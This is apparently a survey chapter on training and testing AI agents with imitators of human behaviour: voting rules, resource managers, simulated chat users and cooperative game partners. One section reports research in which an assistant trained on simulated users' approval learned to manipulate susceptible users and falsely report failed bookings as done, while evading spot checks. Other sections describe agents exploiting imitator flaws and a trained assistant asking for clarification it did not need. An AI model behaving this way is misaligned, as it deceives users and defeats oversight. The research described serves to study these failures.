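The process took seven cycles, 414 groups and about $40,000. In each cycle except the last, the researchers stopped training the rule after 2,000 updates. Training longer would have moved the rule further from any that people had played under in the imitators' training data, and stopping sooner would have meant paying for more rounds of recording.

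People's behaviour seemed to change with the rule. On the contributions recorded in the fourth cycle, the third cycle's imitators had a cross-entropy about 14% higher than the fourth cycle's, and the second cycle's had one about 23% higher. Some of this gap arose because the older imitators had fewer games to learn from and the fourth cycle's had trained on the data used for the comparison.

The rule became harsher over successive cycles. In one situation, where tail players with 8 coins contributed only 2 each and the head contributed nothing, the head's share of the fund fell from about 17% in the fourth cycle to 6% in the seventh. The final rule resembled the one from Democratic AI but needed only 1,242 games instead of 4,809, and no strong rival to train against. It won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, almost the same share as before, but with fewer voters the result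 narrowly missed statistical significance.

Repeated recording gives people a chance to manipulate the rule. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that people who know their play will shape the rule may play differently to influence it. For example, a participant could refuse to contribute until the rule became more generous.

### A shared pool that can run out

In the investment game, players receive new coins every round, however badly the last one went. They have no such guarantee in the common-pool study described earlier, where a manager hands out coins from a pool and the players' repayments grow by 40%. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) gives the study's final results. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 coins. If the manager hands out all of it and the players repay 42 coins, the pool falls to 58.8. To keep the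 pool steady, players must repay 1/1.4 of what they receive, or about 71%.

The researchers compared the trained manager with hand-designed rules that hand out the whole pool. After the first round, player $i$ receives

$$w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where $R$ is the size of the pool and $c_i$ is what the player repaid last time. With $w=1$ everyone gets the same, and with $w=0$ offers are proportional to repayments.

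Forty groups of people played up to 40 rounds under each rule. Under equal sharing, all but 5% of games collapsed before the end. Under proportional sharing, 60% lasted, and under an even mixture of the two rules, 30% did. None of the games that lasted under proportional sharing still had all four players taking part, because a player who repaid nothing received nothing in the next round and so could never repay again.

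The manager was trained to maximise the total amount that players kept, not their votes. Under this manager, 65% of games lasted, and all four players were still taking part in 55% of those. Players kept about 150% more than under proportional sharing, the best of the other rules. Inequality was also lower. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 for proportional sharing.

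The manager shared more equally when the pool was full and favoured reliable players when it was low. The manager cut off players who repaid nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

Koster and colleagues turned this pattern into a simple rule, $w = (R/200)^{22}$, using the imitators to choose the exponent. When the pool is full, $w$ is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 coins $w$ is about 0.32, and at 150 it is practically zero, so the rule is close to proportional sharing until the pool is nearly full. The imitators predicted that this rule would do about as well as the trained manager. With real players it did, and it shared the money more equally. This was a demanding test of the imitators because none of the recordings used to fit them included this rule.

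The researchers then trained a second manager with imitators refitted to the larger set of games. With 80 groups per rule, players kept more money under the second manager than under the simple rule, but the money was again shared less equally. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. They had been told how the simple rule worked but only what the trained manager's goal was, which may explain some of their preference.

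The second manager's success did not depend on players being new to the game. When groups played three games in a row, the amount they kept rose from the first game to the third under this manager and fell under proportional sharing.

### Is the most popular rule a fair one?

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name Democratic AI. They argue that besides finding the most popular policy, democracy needs political leaders who make strategic decisions, organisations that speak for different groups, and public debate. Adding up people's existing preferences gives them no chance to change their minds, as a debate does.

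Players in the investment game could not discuss the rules before voting on them. When Koster and colleagues asked them afterwards about the two rules, players' answers about which rule would make them better off best predicted their votes. Winning such a vote shows that a rule serves the interests of most players, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the rule is fair.

A majority can also vote to exploit a minority. In the investment game the poorer players are the majority, so training a rule to win votes favors helping them. If three players had 10 coins and one had 2, a rule could pay the poorest player nothing, share that player's contribution among the others, and still win three votes out of four. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective. But someone would then have to choose the protections,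 and the method was attractive partly because researchers would not have to decide what is fair.

The criticism does not undermine the experimental results. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on Democratic AI, accept that votes alone give only a limited version of democracy, and they hope language models will also help people deliberate. An article in Communications of the ACM makes a similar objection to one system built for that purpose, arguing that AI can support discussion between citizens but should not replace it.

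### From small games to public policy

The participants in both projects were online workers in the UK and the US. The investment game took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8. The computer assigned players' endowments at random, and players could not talk to each other or move their money elsewhere. A rich player who has earned the money, or who can leave, may react differently to a rule that takes half of it.

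More elaborate simulations do not necessarily produce more realistic policies. Tacchetti and colleagues discuss the AI Economist, a project that trained a tax policy in a simulated economy of self-interested agents that gathered materials and built houses. The policy taxed every income level at more than 50% and some lower incomes at up to 80%, which few governments would consider. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that such results may arise because simulated agents lack real people's rules of thumb and biases.

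Imitators would make the simulated people more realistic, but someone would first have to record how real people behave under the policies in question. HCMD-zero starts with an untrained rule. This is harmless when a bad rule costs players a few pence, but it would be unacceptable for taxes or benefits. Balaguer and colleagues propose ruling out harmful policies in advance or starting from a rule trained in simulation. Koster and colleagues reject the idea of an "AI government" and would let elected representatives decide whether to adopt a rule. The common-pool researchers suggest starting where experiments are safe and data already exist, such as queues at amusement parks or rewards for contributing to online communities.

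## Simulated users for training conversational assistants

WildChat, a public collection of chats between real people and ChatGPT, already has hundreds of thousands of conversations in English alone that an imitator can learn from. The imitator writes the person's side of the conversation, so researchers call it a *user simulator*, and the partner agent is the assistant.

An action is now a whole message instead of one of six moves. A language model writes a message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so behaviour cloning still works. The model learns to predict each token the person typed. Move-matching accuracy is of little use for whole messages, because two people who want the same thing rarely type the same sentence.

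### Why an assistant makes a poor user

The easiest simulator to build is an assistant model prompted to play a user, and most projects have used one. But companies train assistants to write complete, orderly and patient messages, and the models still write this way when they play users. Real users type as little as they can, leave out details, and reveal what they want over several messages.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model on the users' side of WildChat instead. A conversation with five user messages gave them six training examples, one for each message and one for the decision to stop. A simulator also needs a goal, so they had the assistant model GPT-4o summarise what each person wanted. They kept the summaries vague because a simulator given a detailed goal copies it out.

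The larger model, UserLM-8b, was trained on 343,951 conversations. On chats from a separate collection, its perplexity per token was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an assistant model of the same size. The table compares UserLM-8b and GPT-4o as simulated users.

| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
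| Stopping when the person stopped (out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeping to the goal when the assistant suggests another | 71% | 95% | – |

In the test of staying in role, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it usually slipped out of role and answered its own question.

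Naous and colleagues then tested GPT-4o as the assistant in conversations about 65 coding and mathematics problems. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't have people play the user for comparison, so it could be too low. UserLM-8b passed on only about 76% of the information in the problem, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added requirements of its own. A person who needed the answer would probably have supplied the missing details eventually.

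### CollabLLM: crediting a reply with what follows

Developers often train assistants by scoring each reply on its own. This favours an immediate answer over a question, even when the question would lead to a better answer later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used a simulated user to score what a reply leads to:

1. The assistant drafts alternative replies to the user's latest message.
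2. For each draft, the assistant and a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns. The simulated user is GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to play a person who has a particular goal.
3. A scoring rule adds up task success and a model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length.
4. The draft gets the average score of its continuations, and training makes the better drafts more likely.

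For a draft reply $m$ after history $h$, with user goal $g$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big],$$

where $f$ is a possible continuation and $R$ is the scoring rule. The simulated user determines which continuations are likely, as the imitator determined what happened next in Overcooked.

In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote the code at once, but also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not asked for. The trained model first asked which options the user wanted. A judge that saw only the two replies preferred the code, but the question was rated higher when the next two turns were considered, because it led to working code.

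Suppose that an immediate answer is right 50% of the time, an answer after a clarified request is right 90% of the time, and the extra turn costs 0.1. If users clarify with probability $c$ when asked, asking first earns

$$0.5 + 0.4c - 0.1,$$

which beats 0.5 only when $c$ is above 25%. A simulated user that always clarifies will teach the assistant to ask even where most people would not bother to reply.

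CollabLLM sometimes asks for clarification when it doesn't need to. On a test it had not been trained for, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on about 28% of clear questions, up from about 10%.

CollabLLM still worked well with people. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with CollabLLM, the untrained model, or the untrained model told to ask more questions. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. 57% of its users gave their finished document a top rating, compared with 39% of those who used the untrained model. Telling the untrained model to ask more questions did not produce the same gains, and people took longest with that version. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

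### Does a more lifelike user train a better assistant?

The CollabLLM study used only one kind of simulated user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) varied only the simulator. They built all the simulators in the main comparison from the same 14-billion-parameter model, some by prompting it and one by fine-tuning it on the users' side of WildChat. They then trained a separate copy of a small assistant with each simulator.

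In a user study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns, choosing between two assistants' replies at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the simplest prompted simulator to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time, and to the assistant trained with the prompted simulator 57.3% of the time.

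The first result seems to conflict with CollabLLM's success, but the two projects used different assistants and rewards. CollabLLM's reward included a comparison with a real finished article, while Suh and colleagues relied entirely on judge models. A reward tied to the task may make up for some of a simulator's faults.

The user study probably also understates how well prompting can work, because it included only the simplest prompted simulator. On WildBench, a test built from real requests, the untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training raised this to 53.6% with the simplest prompted simulator, 57.7% with a prompted simulator that began with real opening messages and played varied personalities, and 61.5% with the fine-tuned simulator. Better prompting therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the gain from fine-tuning.

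Using a larger model as the simulator improved the assistant only when the simulator was fine-tuned. The assistant met 60.7% of the requirements after training with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter simulator and 64.8% after training with a 32-billion-parameter one. Larger and newer prompted models made no significant difference. Fine-tuning helped most in creative writing, where its advantage over the simplest prompted simulator was about 13 points. It had no significant advantage in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on the conversation.

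### Simulated customers and real ones

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) called direct comparisons of simulated and human users scarce. Two larger comparisons followed in 2026. Both used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent has to change orders or bookings in a database. A language model normally plays the customer, and a program checks the database afterwards.

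*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth. Each person did four of 18 shopping tasks with an agent. The researchers had sorted the tasks by how often the agent completed them in five runs with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, the agent's success rate differed from its simulated rate by an average of 15 percentage points across the difficulty levels. The agent completed 31% of the tasks it had never completed in simulation, but only 39% of those it had completed in three of the five runs.

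Some of this gap comes from the sorting. An agent that can do a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks looked impossible only because of bad luck. This effect cannot explain the differences between groups. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. These rates differed from the simulated ones by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

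Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers used polite expressions in 39% of their messages, about twice as often as people, and asked about twice as many questions. They also examined 45 failed conversations with each group, and the customer alone was at fault in 62% of the failures with people but 40% of those with simulated customers. An agent that trains on such simulations will get too little practice at recovering from customers' mistakes.

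*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers also gave more details at once and complained less when something went wrong.

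The researchers combined comparisons of style, information sharing, clarification, reactions to errors, success rates and ratings of the agent into an index out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. A model that imitates casual chat well can still simulate customers poorly. UserLM-8b scored only 62.0, below many prompted models, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues think it had trouble following the detailed instructions for each task.

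Correcting individual faults by prompting is difficult. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more realistic, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with an instruction to be less polite, which reduced the gap for some groups.

Both studies also paid people to play customers with assigned problems. Someone trying to recover their own money might be more careful or angrier.

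### Simulators trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers can reward a simulator for seeming human, much as GAIL does in games. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed a judge model a user's earlier messages, along with one real message and one simulated one, and asked which was real. The simulator earned a higher reward when the judge favoured its message. They capped the reward because early simulators had learned to write messages that the judge found more human than the real ones.

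They then gave 360 people the same choice. For chat, people picked the rewarded simulator's message 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only been fine-tuned. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, so the fine-tuned simulator was closer, although Wang and colleagues count the higher figure as an improvement. The rewarded simulator may have exaggerated what people expect a human to sound like. On Reddit discussions, the reward helped, raising the figure from 41% to 50%.

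A simulator also has to pursue its goal, but rewarding it for doing so can make it less realistic. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), a reward for covering every part of a task is easy to exploit. The paper's remedy is to give the judge the full task but the simulator only a vaguer version, so the simulator cannot earn the reward by reciting its instructions.

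*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far. Its simulator first learned to predict users' messages. It then trained on 2,155 conversations in which people had explained why they wrote what they did, so that it would produce a private thought before each message. Finally, it trained with reinforcement learning on 24 tasks. One task covered 13 awkward habits, such as judging a reply by a standard the user never mentioned or ignoring a request for clarification.

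The table compares the 9-billion-parameter version with the best prompted model on each measure and with Osim-8B, an earlier purpose-built simulator.

| Measure | Best prompted model | Osim-8B | MIMESIS-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad simulation ability (SOUL-Index) | 64.9 | 58.8 | 65.7 |
| Conversation part of that index | 57.4 | 60.0 | 75.1 |
| Match with real chats (RealUserSim) | 80.6 | 57.7 | 94.0 |
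| Likeness to τ-bench customers, without ratings | 76.7 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Gap in agent's success rate (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.135 | 0.069 |

The three kinds of simulator now differ most in how their conversations unfold. On RealUserSim, MIMESIS-9B matched people's pacing 91% of the time and the best prompted model 73%, while several models kept to a persona almost perfectly. Prompted models were still better at role play and simulated social situations. GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher than MIMESIS-9B at matching the style of τ-bench customers.

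The first two rows favour MIMESIS, because its training included the tasks in that index and used GPT-5.5 as a judge, as the final evaluation did. The success-rate comparison may also be misleading. Phan and colleagues report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, the same rate that Zhou and colleagues found with GPT-5.2. If both papers used the same human conversations, part of the gap between people and simulators comes from using a newer agent with the simulators.

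Phan and colleagues also trained assistants with the simulators. The assistant trained with MIMESIS-9B averaged 29.5 across nine other simulated users, compared with 26.1 for the one trained with GPT-5.5, and scored higher with all nine. The researchers did not test the assistants with people, so the smaller experiment by Suh and colleagues remains the better evidence that a lifelike simulator helps real users.

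### When the simulated user's approval is the reward

A simulated user's reported satisfaction can also serve as a reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants trained on the simulator's satisfaction did better on WildBench than assistants trained on an outside judge's scores, and that their training needed much less computing. But the simulator then also acts as a reward model, and an assistant can earn its approval without helping.

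In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant to win approval from simulated users. The assistant had already been through safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users' harmful habits and claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users would approve of harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from hints in their background and manipulate them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Spot checks can easily miss this. If 2% of conversations are manipulative, a random sample of 50 will contain none of them 36% of the time. Standard tests also often showed no increase in flattery or toxic language.

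Adding safety examples to the training did little to stop the behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad behaviour and gave them recognisable traits, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen with real users. But making the simulator more lifelike would not remove the problem, because some real people are susceptible and a faithful simulator should include them. Removing it requires changing the reward. For example, an assistant rewarded only when the booking exists gains nothing by lying about it.

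Checks on outcomes also have faults. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 71% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successes, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partly successful.

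## When the agent learns the imitator's flaws

The assistant that learned to manipulate 2% of its simulated users had found the ones with whom bad behaviour was rewarded. An agent can exploit an imitator of real people in the same way, because no imitator is exact. Carroll and colleagues warned that a cloned imitator makes errors in unfamiliar situations and that reinforcement learning will exploit them. An imitator that predicts single actions well can still cause problems if it represents too few kinds of people or does not learn from its partner as a person would.

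### How a 2% quirk can ruin an agent

Suppose the agent and a partner are cooks in a kitchen with a single doorway. If they take turns going through it, they earn 100 points a game. If the agent instead stays in the doorway, a human partner would wait, and the pair would earn nothing. But the imitator learned from games in which nobody blocked the doorway for long. When the doorway is blocked, the imitator has a 2% chance at each step of walking off and doing all the jobs on its own side of the kitchen. The agent can then do the rest, and the pair go on to earn 150 points.

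If the agent blocks the doorway and waits, the chance that the imitator walks off within 100 steps is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%, so blocking earns 0.87 × 150 = 130 points on average. The agent therefore learns to block, and with people it scores 0 instead of 100.

This quirk would barely affect the usual measures. Even on a recording of someone waiting at a blocked doorway, giving waiting a probability of 98% instead of 100% adds only 0.02 to the model's cross-entropy. The agent creates a blocked doorway in every game, although people rarely meet one.

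The warning sign is a score that rises with the practice imitator and falls with a held-out one. Suppose the held-out imitator walks off only 0.2% of the time. As the agent switches from taking turns to blocking, its score rises from 100 to 130 with the practice imitator but falls from 100 to 27 with the held-out one. Researchers who track both scores can keep the version of the agent from before the scores diverged.

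This check fails if both imitators have the same quirk, which can easily happen when they have learned from the same collection of games.

### Keeping the partner agent close to human play

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tackled the problem in two-player Hanabi by discouraging the agent itself from making moves that people seldom make. An agent that plays roughly as people do is less likely to reach situations where the imitator's behaviour is arbitrary. Their method, piKL3, builds on the piKL search and has three steps:

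1. **Improve the imitator.** They trained a clone on 235,000 games from Board Game Arena. They then used piKL, anchored to the clone, to generate 250,000 new games at several values of $\lambda$, and trained a new imitator on those. It takes the approximate $\lambda$ as an input, so one network can play at several levels of skill.
2. **Train the partner agent with a penalty.** The agent learns to estimate the points $Q(a)$ that each move will lead to. It then chooses the move with the highest value of $Q(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)$, where $\tau(a)$ is the original clone's probability for that move and $\lambda$ is 0.1.
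3. **Search during play.** Before each move, the agent simulates what might follow. It usually keeps to its trained policy, but the search can overrule a move that would clearly be a disaster. This protects it when a person does something that never came up in training.

The penalty in the second step is mild. A move that people make one time in a thousand has to be worth about 0.6 points more than a move they make half the time (0.1 × ln 500). Hu and colleagues meant the penalty mainly to settle near-ties. It would not keep the agent out of the doorway in the example above, where blocking seems to be worth 30 extra points, so errors that large have to be removed from the imitator.

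Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with a plain best response, an agent trained alongside the clone without a penalty. This agent averaged 23.2 points with the clone, while two copies of the clone averaged only 19.7 together. The researchers suspected that the agent had adapted to the clone's errors.

In the first experiment, 56 people each played one game with the plain best response, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert. All the players had random usernames, so nobody knew which players were programs. Players scored 0 if they lost their third life.

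| People tested | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents did better than the human experts at playing with strangers of mixed ability. But the overall difference between the agents was half a point, and each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the experiment does not show that piKL3 is better. The plain best response scored far less with people than it had with the clone, but this is weak evidence that it exploited the clone's flaws, because many of the people were beginners and piKL3's score fell by about as much.

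In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and got a perfect score in 32% of games, compared with 21.2 points and 23% with the plain best response. Neither difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.097$ for average score and $p = 0.058$ for perfect scores), and the experts knew which agent they were playing with. Hu and colleagues did not have the resources to test the three steps separately, so it is unclear which of them helped.

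### Too few kinds of people

The plain best response did worse with experts than with intermediate players, although experts play better. Hu and colleagues note that strong players tend to use other websites, so the recordings probably contain few of their games. An agent may therefore do well on average but still work badly with a group of people that the imitator hardly represents. Comparing scores for different kinds of partner can reveal this problem.

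A single imitator can also average together people with different habits, as in the corridor example. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* introduced GAMMA, a method that gives each simulated partner a consistent style.

GAMMA trains two networks together. The *encoder* reads a recorded game $\tau$ and summarises the player's style in 16 numbers, $z$. The *decoder* predicts each of the player's actions, $a_t$, from $z$ and the game so far, $h_t$. Training maximises

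$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \ln p(a_t \mid z, h_t)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first part is behaviour cloning with the style as an extra input. The second keeps the styles close to a standard bell curve, so a random draw from the curve should also give a sensible player. Before each practice game, the researchers draw a new $z$, and the decoder plays in that style throughout. A draw between two recorded styles produces a partner who isn't in the recordings, though there may not be any real person who plays that way.

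Fitting such a model takes far more games than people had supplied, so the researchers used 100,000 games between simulated players. To adapt it to human play, they then passed a few dozen human games through the encoder, averaged the resulting styles, and drew new partners from a bell curve centred on that average. They also retrained the decoder on the human games. Retraining the encoder as well was risky with so little data. In an early trial with people, doing so cut the agent's score in one kitchen from 103.8 to 34.1, though a stronger KL penalty later largely solved the problem.

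In the main evaluation, 80 people played one-minute games with nine kinds of agent. They played in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a harder version called Multi-strategy Counter, where soups can contain tomatoes or onions and a wrong ingredient can ruin the soup. The table shows the average scores for five of the agents.

| What the agent practised with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
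|---|---|---|
| One clone | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, fitted to human games only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| A population of simulated players | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA, fitted to that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| The same, steered with human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Steered GAMMA did far better than the single clone in Counter Circuit, but in the other kitchen the gap could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.43$). A model of many styles was not reliably better when it learned only from the small set of human games. Steering added 10 points in one kitchen and 5 in the other. Judging by the standard errors, the 10-point gain is probably real, but the 5-point gain may be due to chance.

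Testing with a held-out imitator would have missed the large difference between the two agents in Counter Circuit. In simulation, the agent trained with a clone ended up scoring about as well with the held-out imitator as the agent trained with steered GAMMA did. The researchers attribute this to the clone-trained agent exploiting that kind of partner, and they relied on people to compare the two agents.

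GAMMA also depends on the variety in its data. One of the simulated populations never learned to use tomatoes. When the researchers fitted GAMMA to it, the generated partners didn't use tomatoes either, and the agent trained with them scored only 34.7 with people in Multi-strategy Counter.

Random draws spend a lot of practice on partners the agent can already handle. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, instead trained a second network to search GAMMA's styles for difficult partners. For a partner $p$ and an agent $c$, it maximises the *regret*,

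$$V(p, p) - V(p, c),$$

which is how much more two copies of the partner score together than the partner scores with the agent. When the researchers searched simply for the lowest score, they found partners who stood in a corner. Such a partner scores nothing with its own copy either, so it has no regret. The decoder stays fixed, which prevents the search from inventing partners that deliberately sabotage the game.

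In a study with 40 people, this agent scored 38% more than the best earlier method in Multi-strategy Counter, but the two did not differ significantly in Counter Circuit. Its training partners came entirely from simulated play, so the experiment supports searching for difficult partners but does not show how the search would work on a model of real people.

MIMIC, the method in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, describes styles of play in words. A model that can interpret images receives eight recordings at a time and generates phrases that distinguish them. The imitator learns to choose actions based on the current situation and one of these descriptions, which the paper likens to a person's inner speech. Another network learns to generate descriptions from recent play, which are used to update the imitator's description periodically. A researcher who wants a particular kind of partner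 can write the first description.

In a task where a robot arm lines up a box, MIMIC succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 66% for the same kind of network without descriptions. With different settings, MIMIC's behaviour was more varied, but its success rate was 72%. A version with random codes in place of the descriptions also did better than the network without descriptions, though by less, so some of the benefit may not depend on what the words mean.

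In Overcooked's Cramped Room, MIMIC and a separate imitator earned 152 points together, and the plain clone earned 116 with the same partner. The higher score does not show that MIMIC is more like a person, since any better cook would raise it. In the Overcooked tests, MIMIC played as a teammate, and its partners were all other imitators. The tests therefore do not show whether an agent that practised with MIMIC would work better with people.

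### Partners that learn

Suppose an agent and a person meet 20 times in a circular kitchen, and the agent always goes clockwise. An imitator without memory would go the wrong way half the time, so they would collide 10 times. A real person might notice the pattern after two collisions and go clockwise from then on. Suppose also that giving way at every meeting would cause delays as bad as 5 collisions. An agent trained with the imitator would learn to give way, because 5 is less than 10. With the person, it would do better to always go clockwise, because they would collide only twice.

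People learn quickly. In the GAMMA study, about half the participants said they were new to Overcooked, and scores improved from one game to the next. An agent's score should therefore rise when it plays repeatedly with the same person. If the score stays flat, the agent may be failing to adapt or to help the person adapt.

One remedy is to give the imitator the history of the game as input, as the Hanabi imitators have. But the imitator can learn how to respond to a partner's habits only from recordings of partners with those habits. If everyone in the recordings gives way sometimes, the imitator has no examples of how people treat an agent that never does.

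Researchers can fill this gap by recording people again with the current agent, which also helps correct errors the agent has begun to exploit. Carroll and colleagues proposed both remedies for Overcooked but tested neither. The HCMD-zero researchers repeated the recording and tested the resulting rule with people. They did not compare it with a version trained on the same number of games recorded all at once, so the benefit of repetition itself remains uncertain.

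*NestRL* simulates partners that adapt, without using recordings. The researchers write simple players that each stick to one recipe, then train a second group with them, which learns to work out which recipe its partner is making. They then freeze the second group and train the agent with it. Existing methods succeeded about 95% of the time with the fixed players but only 35–56% with players that adapted. The same networks succeeded 68–92% of the time after being retrained with adaptive partners.

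In a study with 25 people, the NestRL agent and its human partner delivered a dish in 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for a rival agent trained with fixed partners ($p = 0.024$). The NestRL agent's success rate rose over five consecutive games with the same person, while the rival's stayed flat. The simulated partners it trained with had learned to wait and see, so the NestRL agent learned to choose a recipe first. That could cause trouble with people who also like to take the lead. The researchers plan to base future partners on human behaviour.

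*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) has the agent track its partner's strategy during play. With unfamiliar simulated partners, the agent scored higher than GAMMA in most kitchens, but in Forced Coordination an agent trained with a plain population did better than both.

### Hand-written tests

If an agent fails completely in a situation that arises in 1% of games, its average score falls by only about 1%. That drop is smaller than the standard errors in the GAMMA study, but an agent with a million users would fail many of them. Knott, Carroll and colleagues addressed this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) by borrowing the software engineering practice of writing small tests for unusual cases.

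They began by listing situations that an Overcooked agent ought to handle, then turned each into specific positions where the right response was obvious. They also watched trained agents and played with them to find more weaknesses. The tests fall into three groups:

- **Unusual situations.** Someone has left a finished soup on the counter, for example, and the agent should deliver it.
- **Unusual partners.** The partner is carrying a soup and insists on getting past, so the agent should move out of the way.
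- **Partners the agent can recognise only from memory.** The partner has stopped moving, perhaps because the person has left the keyboard, and the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

Small changes to a position can alter what a trained agent does, so each test has several versions, and the researchers ran the tests 50 times. To check that the tests were reasonable, they tried them on a hand-designed planner, which passed 86% of the first group, 95% of the second and 75% of the third. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% overall.

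The researchers compared these results with each agent's average score alongside 20 held-out partners, ten of them clones and ten hand-designed models of people. The two measures often gave different results. Agents passed more tests when their practice games started from positions in the human recordings instead of always from the beginning. But the average score did not change for agents that practised with clones, and it fell for those that practised with hand-designed models. Anyone who looked only at the average would have rejected this change, even though it made the agents more reliable in unusual situations.

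Agents that practised with a mixture of clones and hand-designed models scored higher on average than agents that practised only with clones, but passed about the same share of tests. The higher score is probably because the held-out partners were also a mixture of the two kinds. Practising with 20 clones instead of one improved both measures, even though all 20 had learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random starting points.

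Knott and colleagues used scripted situations and simulated partners for these comparisons. They had first tried testing with people, but people's play varied so much that detecting a difference would have required a huge number of games. The tests also omit situations with more than one reasonable response. For example, if the partner's hands are empty, fetching an onion and fetching a dish may both be sensible, and the better choice depends on what the partner is about to do.

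## Testing the trained agent, and whether human data were needed

Hand-written tests show how an agent handles particular situations. To judge how well it works with people in general, researchers usually pair it with held-out imitators, which costs almost nothing, and then try the best candidates with real participants. Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play in both ways. This method uses no human data in training, but its agent scored higher with people than their imitator-trained agent did. Their results are therefore also evidence about whether the imitator was needed.

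### Imitators first, then people

Fictitious Co-Play begins with 32 self-play agents that train separately and differ only in their random starting points. The researchers keep three frozen copies of each agent, saved before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training. The main agent then practises with all 96 copies. Agents trained separately settle on different habits, such as circling a kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise, and the earlier copies stand in for less skilled partners.

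This agent and a held-out imitator delivered 10.6 soups a game. When the agent trained without the earlier copies, this fell to 4.7, and deliveries with an untrained partner fell from 8.6 to 1.0. The number of separate agents it trained with mattered less. The agent and the imitator delivered 8.4 soups when it had trained with four agents, and 10.8 when it had trained with 128. In this game, practising with partners of different skill seems to have helped more than practising with partners of many different habits.

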